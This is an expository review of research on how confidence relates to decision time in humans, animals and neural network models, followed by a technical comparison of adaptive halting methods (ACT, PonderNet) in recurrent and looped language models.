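Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen (2014), in *Choice Certainty Is Informed by Both Evidence and Decision Time*, tested whether people do this. Six adults judged whether dots were moving up or down. The share of dots that moved together varied from 0 to 51.2%. Participants watched for as long as they liked, then answered with one eye movement to a long bar above or below the dots. Where they looked along the bar gave their confidence, from guessing at one end to certain at the other. Because they reported direction and confidence at the same time, they couldn't use later evidence to revise their confidence. A sound after each trial indicated whether they were right, so they could learn how decision time relates to accuracy.

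All six were less confident when they responded more slowly to motion of the same strength, and more confident when the motion was stronger but the response time was the same. Since the dots are random, the motion on slow trials might have been weaker by chance, so the researchers repeated identical sequences of dots and measured the actual motion on each trial. Slower responses still went with lower confidence.

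Participants were more confident in fast errors than in slow ones, and five of the six were more confident in errors they made on stronger motion. Confidence in errors can rise with motion strength if it depends partly on decision time, because strong motion leads to quick decisions even when they are wrong. The rise is hard to explain if confidence depends only on how far the evidence falls from the dividing line between "up" and "down", as in *signal detection theory*. Strong upward motion rarely produces evidence for "down", and when it does, the evidence is usually only just on the wrong side, so confidence in errors should fall as motion gets stronger.

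In a second experiment, the researchers changed the decision time directly. On half of the trials with the weakest motion (0% or 3.2%), they played the previous 160 milliseconds of dots backward. This was meant to cancel the evidence from those frames and make participants collect it again. None of the five participants reported noticing anything unusual.

The reversal delayed responses by 223 milliseconds on average. It had no detectable effect on accuracy, and with 1,395 trials a change of 4.5 percentage points would have been statistically significant. But confidence fell by about as much as expected from the longer response times, and the drop was significant in four of the five participants.

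This is good evidence that decision time, or something closely tied to it, affects confidence when accuracy stays about the same. It is weaker evidence that time matters when the accumulated evidence is held fixed. Kiani and colleagues acknowledge that noise in the brain keeps accumulating during the reversal, so the cancellation is only approximate. The reversed dots were also evidence for the opposite answer and may have increased the support for it. People might also respond to how fast evidence builds up instead of to elapsed time.

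The model that the researchers propose uses time and evidence together. Two accumulators race to a bound, one for each answer. The winner is always at the bound when the decision ends, so its level carries no information about accuracy. The loser can be anywhere below, and the further behind it is, the more likely the choice is to be right. But the same gap indicates a higher chance of being right early in a trial than late, so confidence is

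P(correct | level of the loser, decision time)

With its six parameters fitted to response times alone, the model predicted how often participants were right and how their confidence varied with motion strength. Motion strength still affected confidence at a given response time, so time cannot be the only cue to confidence. This rules out the case where the noise in one accumulator is the exact mirror image of the noise in the other, because the losing accumulator's level would then add no information. How the brain would combine time with the losing accumulator's level is left open.

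### Confidence from the losing population

In the attractor model that Berlemont and colleagues fitted to human data, confidence does not depend directly on time. They analyzed data from six people, who saw a striped patch for 100 milliseconds and judged whether it was tilted clockwise or counterclockwise from vertical. The tilts ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 degrees. In some blocks, participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 9 on a slider after each response.

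Berlemont and colleagues assume that confidence rises with Δr, the difference between the two populations' firing rates when one of them crosses the threshold. The winner's rate is then at the threshold, so Δr essentially depends only on the loser's rate. Weak evidence raises the loser's rate, because the loser's stimulus input is J(1 − c), and it also slows the decision. Slow decisions therefore go with low confidence in this model, but two decisions that end with the same Δr get the same confidence, however long each took.

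The researchers fitted the network to each participant's average response times and accuracy at each tilt. They then matched the distribution of Δr to that person's ratings. If someone gave the top rating on 30% of trials, for example, the largest 30% of Δr values counted as top ratings. This matching guarantees the correct distribution of ratings, so the model is tested on whether response time and accuracy vary with the rating as they do in the participant. It reproduced both relations for all six people. An older model with mutual inhibition made large errors at high confidence for three of them.

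Asking participants to rate their confidence also changed the decision process that the ratings are used to study. Participants were slower and more accurate in blocks with ratings, and the networks fitted to those blocks had higher thresholds.

The model can explain the reversed-dots result only if the reversal leaves the losing population more active at the end of the decision. This is possible, since the reversed motion briefly drives that population, but the extra activity might fade before the winning population reaches the threshold. Simulating the reversal in the fitted networks would help settle this.

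### Faster responses after a confident decision

Participants responded about 2% faster on trials that followed a high-confidence rating, after controlling for the tilt, the previous response time and whether the correct answer repeated the previous choice. The simulated networks sped up by almost the same amount, although the fit did not use the order of trials.

In the model, the speedup comes from leftover activity. After each decision, an inhibitory signal pushes both populations back toward rest, but the next stimulus arrives before they get there. After a decision with a large Δr, the network starts the next trial closer to the attractor it has just left. If the next stimulus is weak and calls for the same answer, the network reaches that answer sooner. If the stimulus is strong or calls for the other answer, the leftover activity makes little difference.

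The participants' data fit this prediction. Confidence on the previous trial made a detectable difference only when the stimulus was weak and the answer repeated, and this result was borderline (p = 0.044, six participants). Models in which accumulators race without affecting each other do worse. When Berlemont and colleagues added a similar return to rest between trials to such a model, it predicted no speedup for repeated answers and slower responses for alternating ones.

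The researchers calculate Δr, their measure of confidence, from the attractor network's activity. The same activity affects the start of the next trial and produces the speedup, without anything in the network using Δr. A person could therefore speed up after a confident decision without any part of the brain registering the confidence and adjusting the next decision, though that may happen too. In the experiment, slow responses also tended to follow slow responses. The model does not reproduce this, and the researchers suggest that it may come from higher-order processing.

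### A second network that reads the first

Some behavior seems to require a separate mechanism. In an experiment by Kepecs and colleagues, rats smelled a mixture of two odors, indicated which was stronger, and then waited for a reward. They could give up waiting and start a new trial, and they were more likely to do so after a wrong choice. A rat in this task makes two decisions, one about the odor and one about whether to keep waiting.

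*Neurodynamical theory of decision confidence* (Insabato, 2014) describes in detail a model of this behavior that Insabato, Pannunzi, Rolls and Deco published in 2010. The model has two attractor networks, each with 1,000 simulated neurons. The first chooses between the odors. The second has one population for confidence and one for lack of confidence, which compete in the same way as the two odor populations. The confidence population receives the combined output of both odor populations, while the lack-of-confidence population receives a reference input that levels off at 40 spikes per second. The rat keeps waiting if the confidence population wins and gives up if the other wins.

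The combined output is informative because the odor keeps driving the first network after it has chosen. After a correct choice, most of this input goes to the winning population, which fires faster the more one odor dominates. After an error, most of it goes to the losing population, so the winner fires more slowly. The second network can therefore respond to likely errors without any other information about which odor was stronger.

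Like the model that Berlemont and colleagues use, the two-network model does not need a measure of time, but it uses a different stage of settling. Berlemont and colleagues take Δr when the winner crosses the threshold. The two-network model uses the firing rate that the first network reaches afterward, which Insabato measures over the last second of a three-second trial. This rate varies because the position of the attractor depends on the strength of the evidence.

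*A Bayesian Attractor Model for Perceptual Decision Making* notes that if the attractor moves with the strength of the evidence, and that strength is unknown, the network's present state doesn't reveal how close it is to settling. A moderate firing rate could mean that the evidence is weak, or that it is strong and the network is still settling. A second network that reads the first too early could respond to one case as if it were the other. The modelers avoid this in the simulations partly by choosing when the reference input begins.

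The second network monitors the first, and its output changes what the animal does. But it doesn't change the first network, because connections run only from the first network to the second. *Adaptive neurons compute confidence in a decision network* describes a model in which confidence neurons receive input from both competing populations and send signals back to them.

### One network or two

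The one-network model that Berlemont and colleagues use accounts for graded ratings, response times, accuracy and the effect of one trial on the next. But it has no mechanism for comparing the two firing rates and turning the difference, Δr, into a rating on a slider. In the simulations, the researchers do this themselves. The two-network model includes a mechanism that reads the decision and acts on it, but its output is a choice between waiting and giving up, not a graded rating.

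Experiments with monkeys suggest that an animal may sometimes be able to act on its confidence without a separate network. Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, describe an experiment in which monkeys judged the direction of moving dots but could, on some trials, choose a smaller, guaranteed reward instead. A monkey that takes the guaranteed reward more often when the dots are ambiguous appears to be assessing its own decision. Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, recorded from the parietal cortex during this task and found that the neurons that represent the forming decision also represent how certain it is.

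Insabato, Pannunzi and Deco (2017), in *Multiple Choice Neurodynamical Model of the Uncertain Option Task*, reproduce the monkeys' behavior with a single network in which the certain reward competes with the two directions of motion. The certain reward is more likely to win when neither direction has a clear lead, and nothing monitors the competition. Insabato therefore uses a separate confidence network for the rats but not for the monkeys. This difference makes sense because the certain reward is available to the monkeys before they commit to a direction, whereas a rat that gives up waiting has already made its choice.

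| Model | What varies with confidence | What reads it | What the reading changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two accumulators (Kiani and colleagues) | Level of the loser and decision time | A learned association, with no specified mechanism | Where on the bar a person looks |
| One attractor network (Berlemont and colleagues) | Difference in firing rates at the threshold | The researchers' formula | Nothing in the network |
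| Two attractor networks (Insabato) | Combined firing rate after the choice | The second network | Whether the rat keeps waiting |
| One network with three options (Insabato and colleagues) | How far one direction leads the other | No separate reader | Whether the monkey takes the certain reward |

*Confidence through consensus* (Paz, Insabato and colleagues, 2016) instead proposes that many loosely connected modules work on the same decision, and that confidence depends on how much they agree. Measuring that agreement would again require a reader.

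Disrupting brain regions could help distinguish these models. If a separate network reads the decision, disrupting it should change how long rats wait but not which odor they choose. If a single network does both jobs, disrupting it should usually affect both waiting and choice. A 2014 study by Lak, cited by Berlemont and colleagues, found that rats need the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, to adjust their waiting optimally to their confidence. This is consistent with a separate network, though a region can be necessary for acting on confidence without being where the brain computes it.

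Recordings offer less direct evidence. Insabato found neurons in monkey premotor cortex whose activity varied gradually with confidence, and others whose activity switched between two levels. A second attractor network would produce such switching, but these recordings alone can't show that the neurons were responding to a decision made elsewhere.

Both the one-network model that Berlemont and colleagues use and the two-network model predict that confidence in errors falls as the evidence gets stronger. Berlemont and colleagues observed this in their participants. Kiani and colleagues, whose participants reported choice and confidence simultaneously, found that confidence in errors rose instead. They had warned that this pattern might weaken or reverse if people reported their confidence after choosing, as the participants with the slider did. The extra time could let people notice a mistake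 and lower their rating. Neither model predicts the rise, so it doesn't help decide between them. It does suggest that confidence at the moment of choice depends on something both models leave out, and decision time is a good candidate.

### Traces of time in the parietal cortex

If confidence depends on decision time, some trace of that time must remain in the brain when the decision ends. In the two-population model, the winner's firing rate is always the same at the threshold, so only the loser's activity can differ much between fast and slow decisions. But real populations contain many neurons, and their average can hide differences between them.

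Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, looked for such differences in recordings from two monkeys that were judging moving dots. They analyzed parietal neurons that become active when a monkey plans to look at a particular target. When the monkey chooses that target, these neurons represent the winner of the race. Their average activity reaches about the same level just before the eye movement, whether the decision was fast or slow.

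The researchers trained a classifier on the activity of the individual neurons between 150 and 50 milliseconds before the eye movement. It distinguished correct choices from errors with an AUROC of 0.72, meaning it gave a random correct choice a higher score than a random error 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A similar analysis distinguished slow decisions from fast ones with an AUROC of 0.85. The monkey's gaze position distinguished correct choices from errors with an AUROC of only 0.57, so small differences in eye movements don't explain the result.

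Two types of neurons carried most of this information. One type fired more when the motion was strong and the decision was fast, and the other fired more the longer the decision had lasted. These tendencies cancel out in the average, which is why it looks the same every time. Each group's average activity on a trial, used together, predicted accuracy as well as the activity of all the neurons did.

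This counts against models in which confidence comes mainly from the loser, because the neurons carried more information about accuracy when they represented the winner. The result also shows that the state at the moment of choice can contain information about elapsed time without a separate clock. But the monkeys never reported their confidence, and an external classifier extracted the signal. Zylberberg and Shadlen acknowledge that the monkeys may not use it, but argue that other brain areas could easily read it, since a weighted sum of the neurons' activity is enough. Those areas would need different weights from the ones that best identify the monkey's choice, which gave an AUROC of only 0.57 for accuracy.

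Even if the brain uses such a signal, confidence is probably more than a measure of speed. *Effective connectivity predicts distributed neural coding of perceptual decision confidence* reports that human brain regions influence one another differently in confident decisions than in fast ones.

### Which part of the delay counts

Response time includes both the time taken to reach an answer and the time taken to give it. The reversed dots lengthened the time taken to reach an answer, while Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023), in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, lengthened the time taken to give one. Forty students judged whether the conclusions of 48 short arguments followed from their premises. They gave a quick first answer with the mouse, rated how likely it was to be right on a seven-point scale, and then reconsidered with no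 time limit. For half of the arguments, the computer slowed the mouse, which made the first answer take about three seconds longer.

The delay made almost no difference to how right the answers felt. The average rating was 5.10 with the slow mouse and 5.12 with the normal one, and a Bayesian analysis favored no effect by a factor of nearly six. Ratings did tend to be slightly lower when students took longer to begin moving the mouse (the average correlation was −0.17). A second experiment also found no effect of slowing the response. By contrast, less than a quarter of a second of extra deliberation lowered confidence in the experiment with dots, although the two tasks are very different.

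These results suggest that people respond to how long an answer takes to form, not to the total response time. But Stewart and colleagues told participants in advance that the mouse would sometimes be slow, which could also explain the results. People who know why a response took longer can discount the delay, much as they can discount a word's familiarity when they know it comes from clear print. A delay with a hidden cause might still have affected the ratings.

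Other work does find effects of carrying out a response. In one experiment that Stewart and colleagues review, people who wrote words with their nondominant hand thought they had learned them less well, but later recalled them just as well. In another, people judging how well someone else had learned a list of items relied on how long that person had studied each item, even when they could see the items themselves. These are judgments about learning, so they may draw on different cues from confidence in a decision.

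Correlations between total response time and confidence can't show whether people use the time itself to judge their confidence. Zhou and Jia (2023), in *The Impact of Item Difficulty on Judgment of Confidence*, gave 37 students visual reasoning problems and found that longer response times predicted lower confidence even after controlling for each problem's difficulty, measured as the share of students who solved it. But a student who was slow on a generally easy problem may have found it hard, and may have been less confident for that reason.

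### Response times from a recurrent vision network

Researchers can also derive something like a response time from an artificial network. In *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues trained a recurrent network on visual tasks such as judging whether two dots lie on the same object. At each step, the network outputs an amount of evidence for each answer, and the less evidence there is in total, the higher the uncertainty. The researchers take the area under the curve of uncertainty over the whole run, which is large if the network remains uncertain for a long time. The area was larger when the dots were further apart, and people also take longer to respond in those cases. In another task, where people predicted which of two baskets a falling ball would land in, the correlation between the area and human response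 times was 0.31. That accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between images, but the researchers used no human response times in training. They calculate the area from the network's outputs after the run, and the network never receives it, so it can't use the area to stop or to change its answer.

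## Adaptive computation time and PonderNet

A halting unit's output determines how many updates the network makes, whereas the uncertainty calculated for the vision network did not affect its run. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduced ACT, which stops the network once the unit's outputs add up to nearly 1. Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, instead treated each output as the chance of stopping at that update. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, call these the two standard designs. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) places the exit gate of the looped language model Ouro in the same family. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a puzzle solver, also has a trained halting head.

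Adaptive computation time and PonderNet both train the halting unit to balance the benefit of further updates against a penalty that the designers choose. Neither method trains it to detect that the network has settled.

### How ACT stops

Graves worked with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a state from each item to the next. Such a network normally makes one update per item, but ACT lets it make several. An extra input is on only during the first update for each item, so the network can distinguish a new item from further work on the same one.

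After update n, the halting unit reads the state sₙ and outputs

hₙ = σ(W sₙ + b)

where σ is the sigmoid and training sets W and b. A fixed procedure adds up these outputs and stops at the first update, N, at which the total reaches 1 − ε. Graves set ε to 0.01. Without this allowance the network would always need at least two updates, because a sigmoid never quite reaches 1.

Each update before the last then gets a weight equal to its halting output. The last gets the *remainder*, which is whatever is needed to bring the weights to 1:

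R = 1 − (h₁ + … + hₙ), summed up to update N − 1

The network's answer for the item is the weighted average of its outputs after each update, and the state it carries to the next item is the weighted average of its states. So the halting unit determines both how long the network runs and how much each update counts. It also affects everything the network does later in the sequence, through the averaged state.

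If computation were free, the network would tend to keep going for as long as possible, so Graves added a charge to the training loss:

loss = prediction error + τ(N + R)

N + R is the *ponder cost* of an item, and τ sets how heavily training penalizes it. N is a whole number with no useful gradient, so training treats it as a constant and reduces R. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) notes that the ponder cost is differentiable only through this remainder. Reducing R still shortens the computation because it raises the halting outputs before the last update. *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016), which applied ACT to image networks, explains that higher early outputs make an earlier stop more likely.

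Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov (2017) point out in *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* that the ponder cost jumps whenever N changes. Suppose the first two outputs are 0.68 and 0.3. Their total is 0.98, so the network needs a third update and the cost is 3 + 0.02 = 3.02. If the first output rises to 0.69, the network stops after two updates and the cost is 2 + 0.31 = 2.31. The gradient used in training reflects the gradual change in cost on either side of this drop but not the drop itself.

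### How PonderNet stops

In PonderNet, the unit's output λₙ is the probability of stopping at update n if the network has not stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at update n is therefore

pₙ = λₙ(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ₋₁)

At inference, the network stops with probability λₙ after each update. When it stops, it outputs its current prediction, with no averaging.

During training there are no draws. The network runs until it has covered at least 95% of the stopping probability, and the loss scores the prediction after every update:

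loss = Σ pₙLₙ + β KL(p ‖ p_G)

Lₙ is the error of the prediction after update n, so the first term is the expected error of a network that stops at random in this way. The second term is a penalty, weighted by β. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are the same. The comparison distribution p_G, called the prior, is geometric, with the same chance λ_p of stopping at every update. Its average is 1/λ_p updates, or five if λ_p is 0.2.

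Banino and colleagues want the penalty to encourage the network to try different stopping points and to discourage it from running longer than expected under the prior. They say they do not explicitly minimize the number of updates.

### Both methods on the same three outputs

Suppose a halting unit outputs 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 after the first three updates.

| Update | Unit output | ACT running total | ACT weight | PonderNet chance of stopping here | PonderNet chance of still running |
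|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.441 | 0.189 |

With ε at 0.01, ACT stops at the third update, because the halting outputs sum to 0.4 after two updates, below the threshold of 0.99, and to 1.1 after three. The remainder is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the ponder cost is 3.6. ACT weights the third update by this remainder instead of its output of 0.7, so any third output of 0.59 or more would have had the same effect.

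PonderNet reaches the second update with probability 0.9 and stops there with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. It reaches the third with probability 0.63 and stops there with probability 0.63 × 0.7 = 0.441. That leaves a probability of 0.189 for later updates.

An output of 0.3 therefore always means a 30% chance of stopping now in PonderNet, but in ACT its effect depends on the total of the earlier outputs. If that total is 0.1, the network makes another update, and if it is 0.8, the run ends. The procedure that adds up the outputs keeps the total outside the network's state, so the halting unit has no direct access to it.

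The two losses also measure error differently. Suppose the correct answer is 1, and the network outputs 0, 0.5 and 1 after the three updates and 1 after any later update. ACT takes a weighted average of the outputs, 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.75, and computes its squared error, 0.0625. PonderNet computes the squared error of each output and then takes a weighted average of the errors. Outputs of 1 have no error, so the result is 0.1 × 1 + 0.27 × 0.25 = 0.1675.

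### ACT on synthetic tasks and Wikipedia

Graves tested ACT on four synthetic problems, training 20 networks for each value of τ. In the first problem, parity, the network received 64 numbers at once and had to report whether the number of 1s was odd. Between 1 and 64 of the numbers were 1 or −1, and the rest were 0. Without ACT, the average error was almost 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. With τ at 0.03 or below, it was under 5%. In the more successful networks, the number of updates grew roughly in proportion to the number of nonzero inputs.

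In the second problem, each input listed up to ten logical operations for the network to apply in turn. Networks without ACT got about 20% of the sequences wrong, while those with τ at 0.01 or below made almost no errors. But some networks took more than ten updates to evaluate a single operation, the easiest case, so the amount of pondering did not simply increase with difficulty. Graves suggests that these networks had learned one method for short lists and another for long ones.

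ACT networks solved the third problem, adding numbers of up to five digits, at every value of τ. The ones that used the least computation needed about one extra update per extra digit. In the fourth problem, sorting up to 15 numbers, ACT reduced the error from about 12% to about 6%, but the best networks needed roughly nine times as much computation.

In the last experiment, the network read text from Wikipedia one character at a time and predicted the next character. ACT made little difference to the error, but the network made more updates at the spaces between words, and more still at commas and full stops. The character after a full stop is easy to predict, since it is almost always a space. Graves suggests that the extra updates helped to predict the next word or sentence. The network made no extra updates on two ID numbers, whose digits are essentially random, even though its uncertainty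 and error were both high.

Some of ACT's advantage may come from making more updates rather than from choosing their number for each input. *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) gave a network the same number of updates for every item and found that it did as well as ACT or better on the tasks tested. Researchers have to choose that number for each task, but they also have to choose τ for ACT.

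### PonderNet on longer inputs and bAbI

Banino and colleagues repeated the parity experiment with ten random starts per method. PonderNet was more accurate than ACT and used fewer updates. They then lengthened the inputs to 96 numbers, trained on cases with 1 to 48 nonzero elements, and tested on cases with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfectly accurate, while ACT remained at chance. PonderNet used about five updates on these inputs, almost twice as many as in the first test.

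This is good evidence that PonderNet can learn a procedure that works beyond its training range and that it runs longer on harder problems. It doesn't show that the halting unit responds to the network's progress. The difficulty of a parity problem depends on the number of nonzero elements in the input, so a halting unit could produce the same pattern by estimating that number from the first state, without measuring progress at all.

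On bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of question about short stories, PonderNet's average error was 0.15%. The Universal Transformer, a network of the same type that used ACT, averaged 0.29%. Both solved all 20 tasks, and the spread across runs was larger than the difference between them. The difference in computation was much clearer, as PonderNet took 1,658 steps and the Universal Transformer took 10,161.

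A third test required the network to link two images, A and C, after seeing A paired with B and B paired with C. PonderNet was right 97.9% of the time, the Universal Transformer 85.6%, and MEMO, a network designed for this task, 98.3%.

### What ACT rewards

Graves derives how the loss changes if the halting output at an update n before the last rises slightly. This moves a little weight from the last update to update n, so

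∂loss/∂hₙ = (∂L/∂y)·(yₙ − y_N) + (∂L/∂s)·(sₙ − s_N) − τ

Here L is the prediction error, and y and s are the averaged output and state. The first term is the effect on the error of using slightly more of the earlier output and slightly less of the last one. The second is the same effect for the state, which matters for later items. The third is the saving in ponder cost. Training raises the halting unit's output if the sum is negative, which happens when the earlier output and state would do almost as well as the last ones, or better.

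The second term is consistent with the network's extra updates at full stops. These updates hardly help it predict the next character, but they can improve the state it carries into the next sentence.

The formula doesn't measure whether the state has stopped changing, but settling affects training indirectly. If the state has settled by update n, then yₙ equals y_N and sₙ equals s_N, so the first two terms vanish and only −τ is left. Training then raises the halting unit's output. This increase comes entirely from the time penalty τ, so if τ were zero, a perfectly settled state would give the unit no training signal.

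The first two terms can also be zero or negative when the state has not settled. The state may still be changing in ways that do not affect the error, or it may be getting worse. The target may also be impossible to predict, as with the ID numbers, so that more updates would change the state without improving the prediction. A high halting output can therefore mean either that the problem is solved or that more updates would not help solve it.

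ACT averages the network's outputs across updates, which makes its halting outputs even harder to interpret. Suppose the correct answer is 1 and the network outputs 0 after one update and 2 after the next. If each gets a weight of one half, the average is right, although neither output is. The halting output at the first update is then 0.5 because the average requires that weight, so it doesn't show whether the network was half finished.

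Experiments suggest that trained networks rely on such mixtures. Figurnov and colleagues trained an image classifier with ACT, then stopped it at the first halting output above 0.5 and used only the result from that update. Accuracy fell by at least 5%. Wu and colleagues trained looped language models on a weighted mixture of the states from up to eight iterations. Using only the last state raised the prediction loss by about 0.2 bits per byte of text, nearly as much as the difference in loss between their smallest model and one nine times its size.

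In those models, the average stopping point implied by the stopping probabilities was under four iterations. But when each token was stopped once its cumulative stopping probability reached 90%, tokens ran for 7.6 to 7.9 of the eight iterations on average. Many tokens had more than 10% of their probability on the last iteration, so they ran all eight however low their average stopping point was.

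Graves had already found that a network can exploit the way its designers measure computation. When he penalized the expected number of updates instead of N + R, the networks learned to set the first halting output just below the threshold, set the following ones to zero, and stop much later. For example, a network with halting outputs of 0.98, eight zeros and then 1 would run for ten updates, but the penalty would count only the expected number, 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18. The last update would have a weight of only 0.02, but the network could make the state and output at that update large enough to dominate the average.

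### What PonderNet rewards

PonderNet avoids this trick because it scores each prediction separately. If the network has a 98% chance of stopping at the first update, a good answer at the tenth can't make up for a bad first answer.

Its penalty looks different from a charge for computation, but it contains one. Writing out the divergence from a geometric prior gives

KL(p ‖ p_G) = c × (expected number of updates) − H(p) + constant, where c = −ln(1 − λ_p)

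H(p) is the entropy of the stopping distribution, which is higher when the distribution is more spread out. PonderNet's loss therefore rises by βc for each expected update and falls as the stopping point becomes more uncertain. Figurnov and colleagues had found the same link in 2017 by starting from ACT, which they described as an ad hoc approximation to a model with a geometric prior. In that model, the penalty per update is −ln(1 − α), where α is the prior's chance of stopping.

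We can also work out which stopping probabilities would minimize the loss if the unit could choose them freely for a given series of errors. The answer is

pₙ₊₁/pₙ = (1 − λ_p) exp((Lₙ − Lₙ₊₁)/β)

Stopping one update later is more probable only if the extra update reduces the error by more than βc. With λ_p at 0.5 and β at 0.01, this threshold is about 0.007. If the next update reduces the error by 0.05, stopping after it should be about 74 times as likely as stopping before it.

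Suppose the network has settled and its error no longer changes. The ratio is then 1 − λ_p at every update, and if there is no upper limit on updates, the best halting output is λ_p. For the same settled state, the best output would therefore be 0.1 under a prior with λ_p = 0.1 and 0.5 under a prior with λ_p = 0.5. The same is true of a state that keeps changing without affecting the error.

In the parity experiments, PonderNet did not follow the prior this closely. With λ_p at 0.1, which corresponds to ten updates on average, the networks used about three. This may be because their predictions got worse if they ran longer. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) notes that this kind of loss gives more training weight to the depths where the network is more likely to stop, so later updates may receive little training. Training may also have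 failed to find the best stopping probabilities.

A real halting unit can't measure the error because it doesn't have the correct answer. It has to estimate from the current state whether further updates are likely to help, based on what happened after similar states in training. This estimate may be useful information about the computation, and in some ways more useful than knowing whether the state has settled. But it is a prediction of improvement, and how closely it corresponds to settling depends on the task.

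### The same settling with different stopping points

The update that halves the state and adds 1 shows how much settling time and halting time can differ. Starting from 0, the state approaches 2 and is within 0.01 of it after eight updates. Suppose the state is also the network's answer, and its error is the squared distance from a target. The network makes at least one update and stops when the next would reduce the error by less than the penalty for making it. The table gives the number of updates for three tasks with different targets.

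| Cost per update | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 6 | 11 |

The state follows the same path in every case. If the target is 1, the network has the correct answer after one update and then moves away from it, so it should stop when it has barely begun to settle. If the target is 3, the network settles toward a wrong answer and never reaches the target, but each update brings it slightly closer, so it should run longest in this case.

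The network stops at about the time its state settles if the answer keeps improving for as long as the state keeps moving, and if the penalty for each update is small compared with the improvement. In the columns for targets 2 and 3, lowering the penalty delays the stop until the state is close to its fixed point. In the column for target 1, no penalty is low enough to delay the stop that long.

In *LT2*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that ACT lets a looped language model stop early on tokens whose representations have already stabilized. A halting unit could do this, and in a well-behaved network it may often do so. They also describe the unit's output as an estimate of whether more iterations are needed, which is closer to what the loss trains. Wu and colleagues wanted successive states in their models to settle, so they added a separate penalty to encourage this, because the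 halting losses don't include one.

In *RecurTrace*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a halting head directly to predict whether more computation would help. They added loops to a pretrained language model and kept its original weights frozen. For each training example, they measured the error after different numbers of loops and labeled a state "continue" if any deeper loop reduced the error by more than a set margin. On a set of mathematics questions, accuracy was 50.0% with one loop, 54.7% with two, 53.6% with eight and 47.5% with sixteen. A head that waited for the state to settle could easily have continued past two loops, where accuracy was highest.

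With a minimum of two loops, the trained head reached 56.9% using 2.04 loops on average. It stopped after two loops on about 97% of questions, and its advantage came from the few it ran longer. Without the minimum, it mostly stopped after one loop.

### How the cost moves the stopping point

The loss balances improvement against a penalty for computation, so changing the penalty can move the stopping point even if the task and architecture stay the same. In Graves's experiment with logical operations, high values of the time penalty τ reduced the networks to one update per input, so they behaved just like networks without ACT and the number of updates no longer distinguished one input from another.

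Wang and colleagues found the same collapse when they trained ACT and PonderNet heads on their frozen model. They tried three penalty strengths for each method, from 0.001 to 0.1. All six heads stopped after one loop, which lowered accuracy by almost five percentage points compared with two loops. They attribute this to adding the penalty to a model that is already trained and frozen, and do not treat it as evidence against either method as originally designed.

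Other researchers have also had trouble when training the whole model. Deng and colleagues report that small changes in the weight of the ponder cost could switch a looped model from stopping every token after one iteration to running every token to the limit. They used a fixed number of iterations instead. In experiments on binary addition, *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* found that a PonderNet-style loss was sensitive to the order of the training data. It often led to a nearly fixed stopping point, even with a term that rewarded variety.

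PonderNet was less sensitive on parity. Of the priors that Banino and colleagues tried, only λ_p = 0.9 prevented PonderNet from solving the task, because that prior allowed an average of about one update. This shows robustness only to the shape of the prior, since they kept its strength, β, at 0.01 throughout.

Wu and colleagues trained language models with PonderNet's loss and varied β, the weight on the term that pulls the stopping distribution toward a prior. Their prior stopped with probability one quarter at each iteration, up to a limit of eight. With β at 0.01, tokens ran for more than six iterations, even under a rule that stopped them once their cumulative stopping probability reached 5%. Under the same rule, they ran for fewer than two iterations when β was 0.1.

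At this middle strength, the head's output did carry information about individual tokens. Wu and colleagues used a rule that stopped tokens after about three iterations, then randomly shuffled the iteration counts among the tokens. The loss rose by 0.008 bits per byte, about two-fifths of the model's advantage over a model without a halting head. So the head was giving more iterations to the tokens that benefited from them, although most of the advantage came from the model being better at shallow depths in general.

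With β at 1, this information largely disappeared. Stopping each token when its cumulative stopping probability reached 40%, 50% or 70% gave averages of 2.01, 3.00 and 4.00 iterations, with nearly every token stopping at the same iteration under each rule. The prior alone reaches those percentages at iterations 2, 3 and 4, so the head had learned to reproduce the prior almost regardless of the token.

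## Halting signals that track a countdown or a cycle

Halting units trained with a ponder cost learn roughly whether more computation would improve the output enough to justify the added penalty. Many recurrent networks learn to stop without this penalty. They produce their output one token at a time, and one of the possible tokens means "end of output". They learn when to emit this token the same way they learn when to emit any other, so they can stop at the right moment even though their state has not settled.

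### Entering the region where the end token wins

Dräger (2026), in *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, trained small networks on a copying task. The network reads eight symbols of 16 kinds, then an instruction to produce two, three or four copies. It should output that many copies and then the end token. It receives no input while producing them, not even its own previous outputs, so its state after the instruction determines everything that follows.

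After each update, the network scores every token and outputs the one with the highest score. The end token's margin is

m(h) = score of the end token − highest score of any other token

The states with a positive margin form a region, and the network stops when its state first enters it. The *stopping time* of a state h is therefore

τ(h) = the smallest u ≥ 0 for which m(Fᵘ(h)) > 0

where Fᵘ(h) is the state after u more updates.

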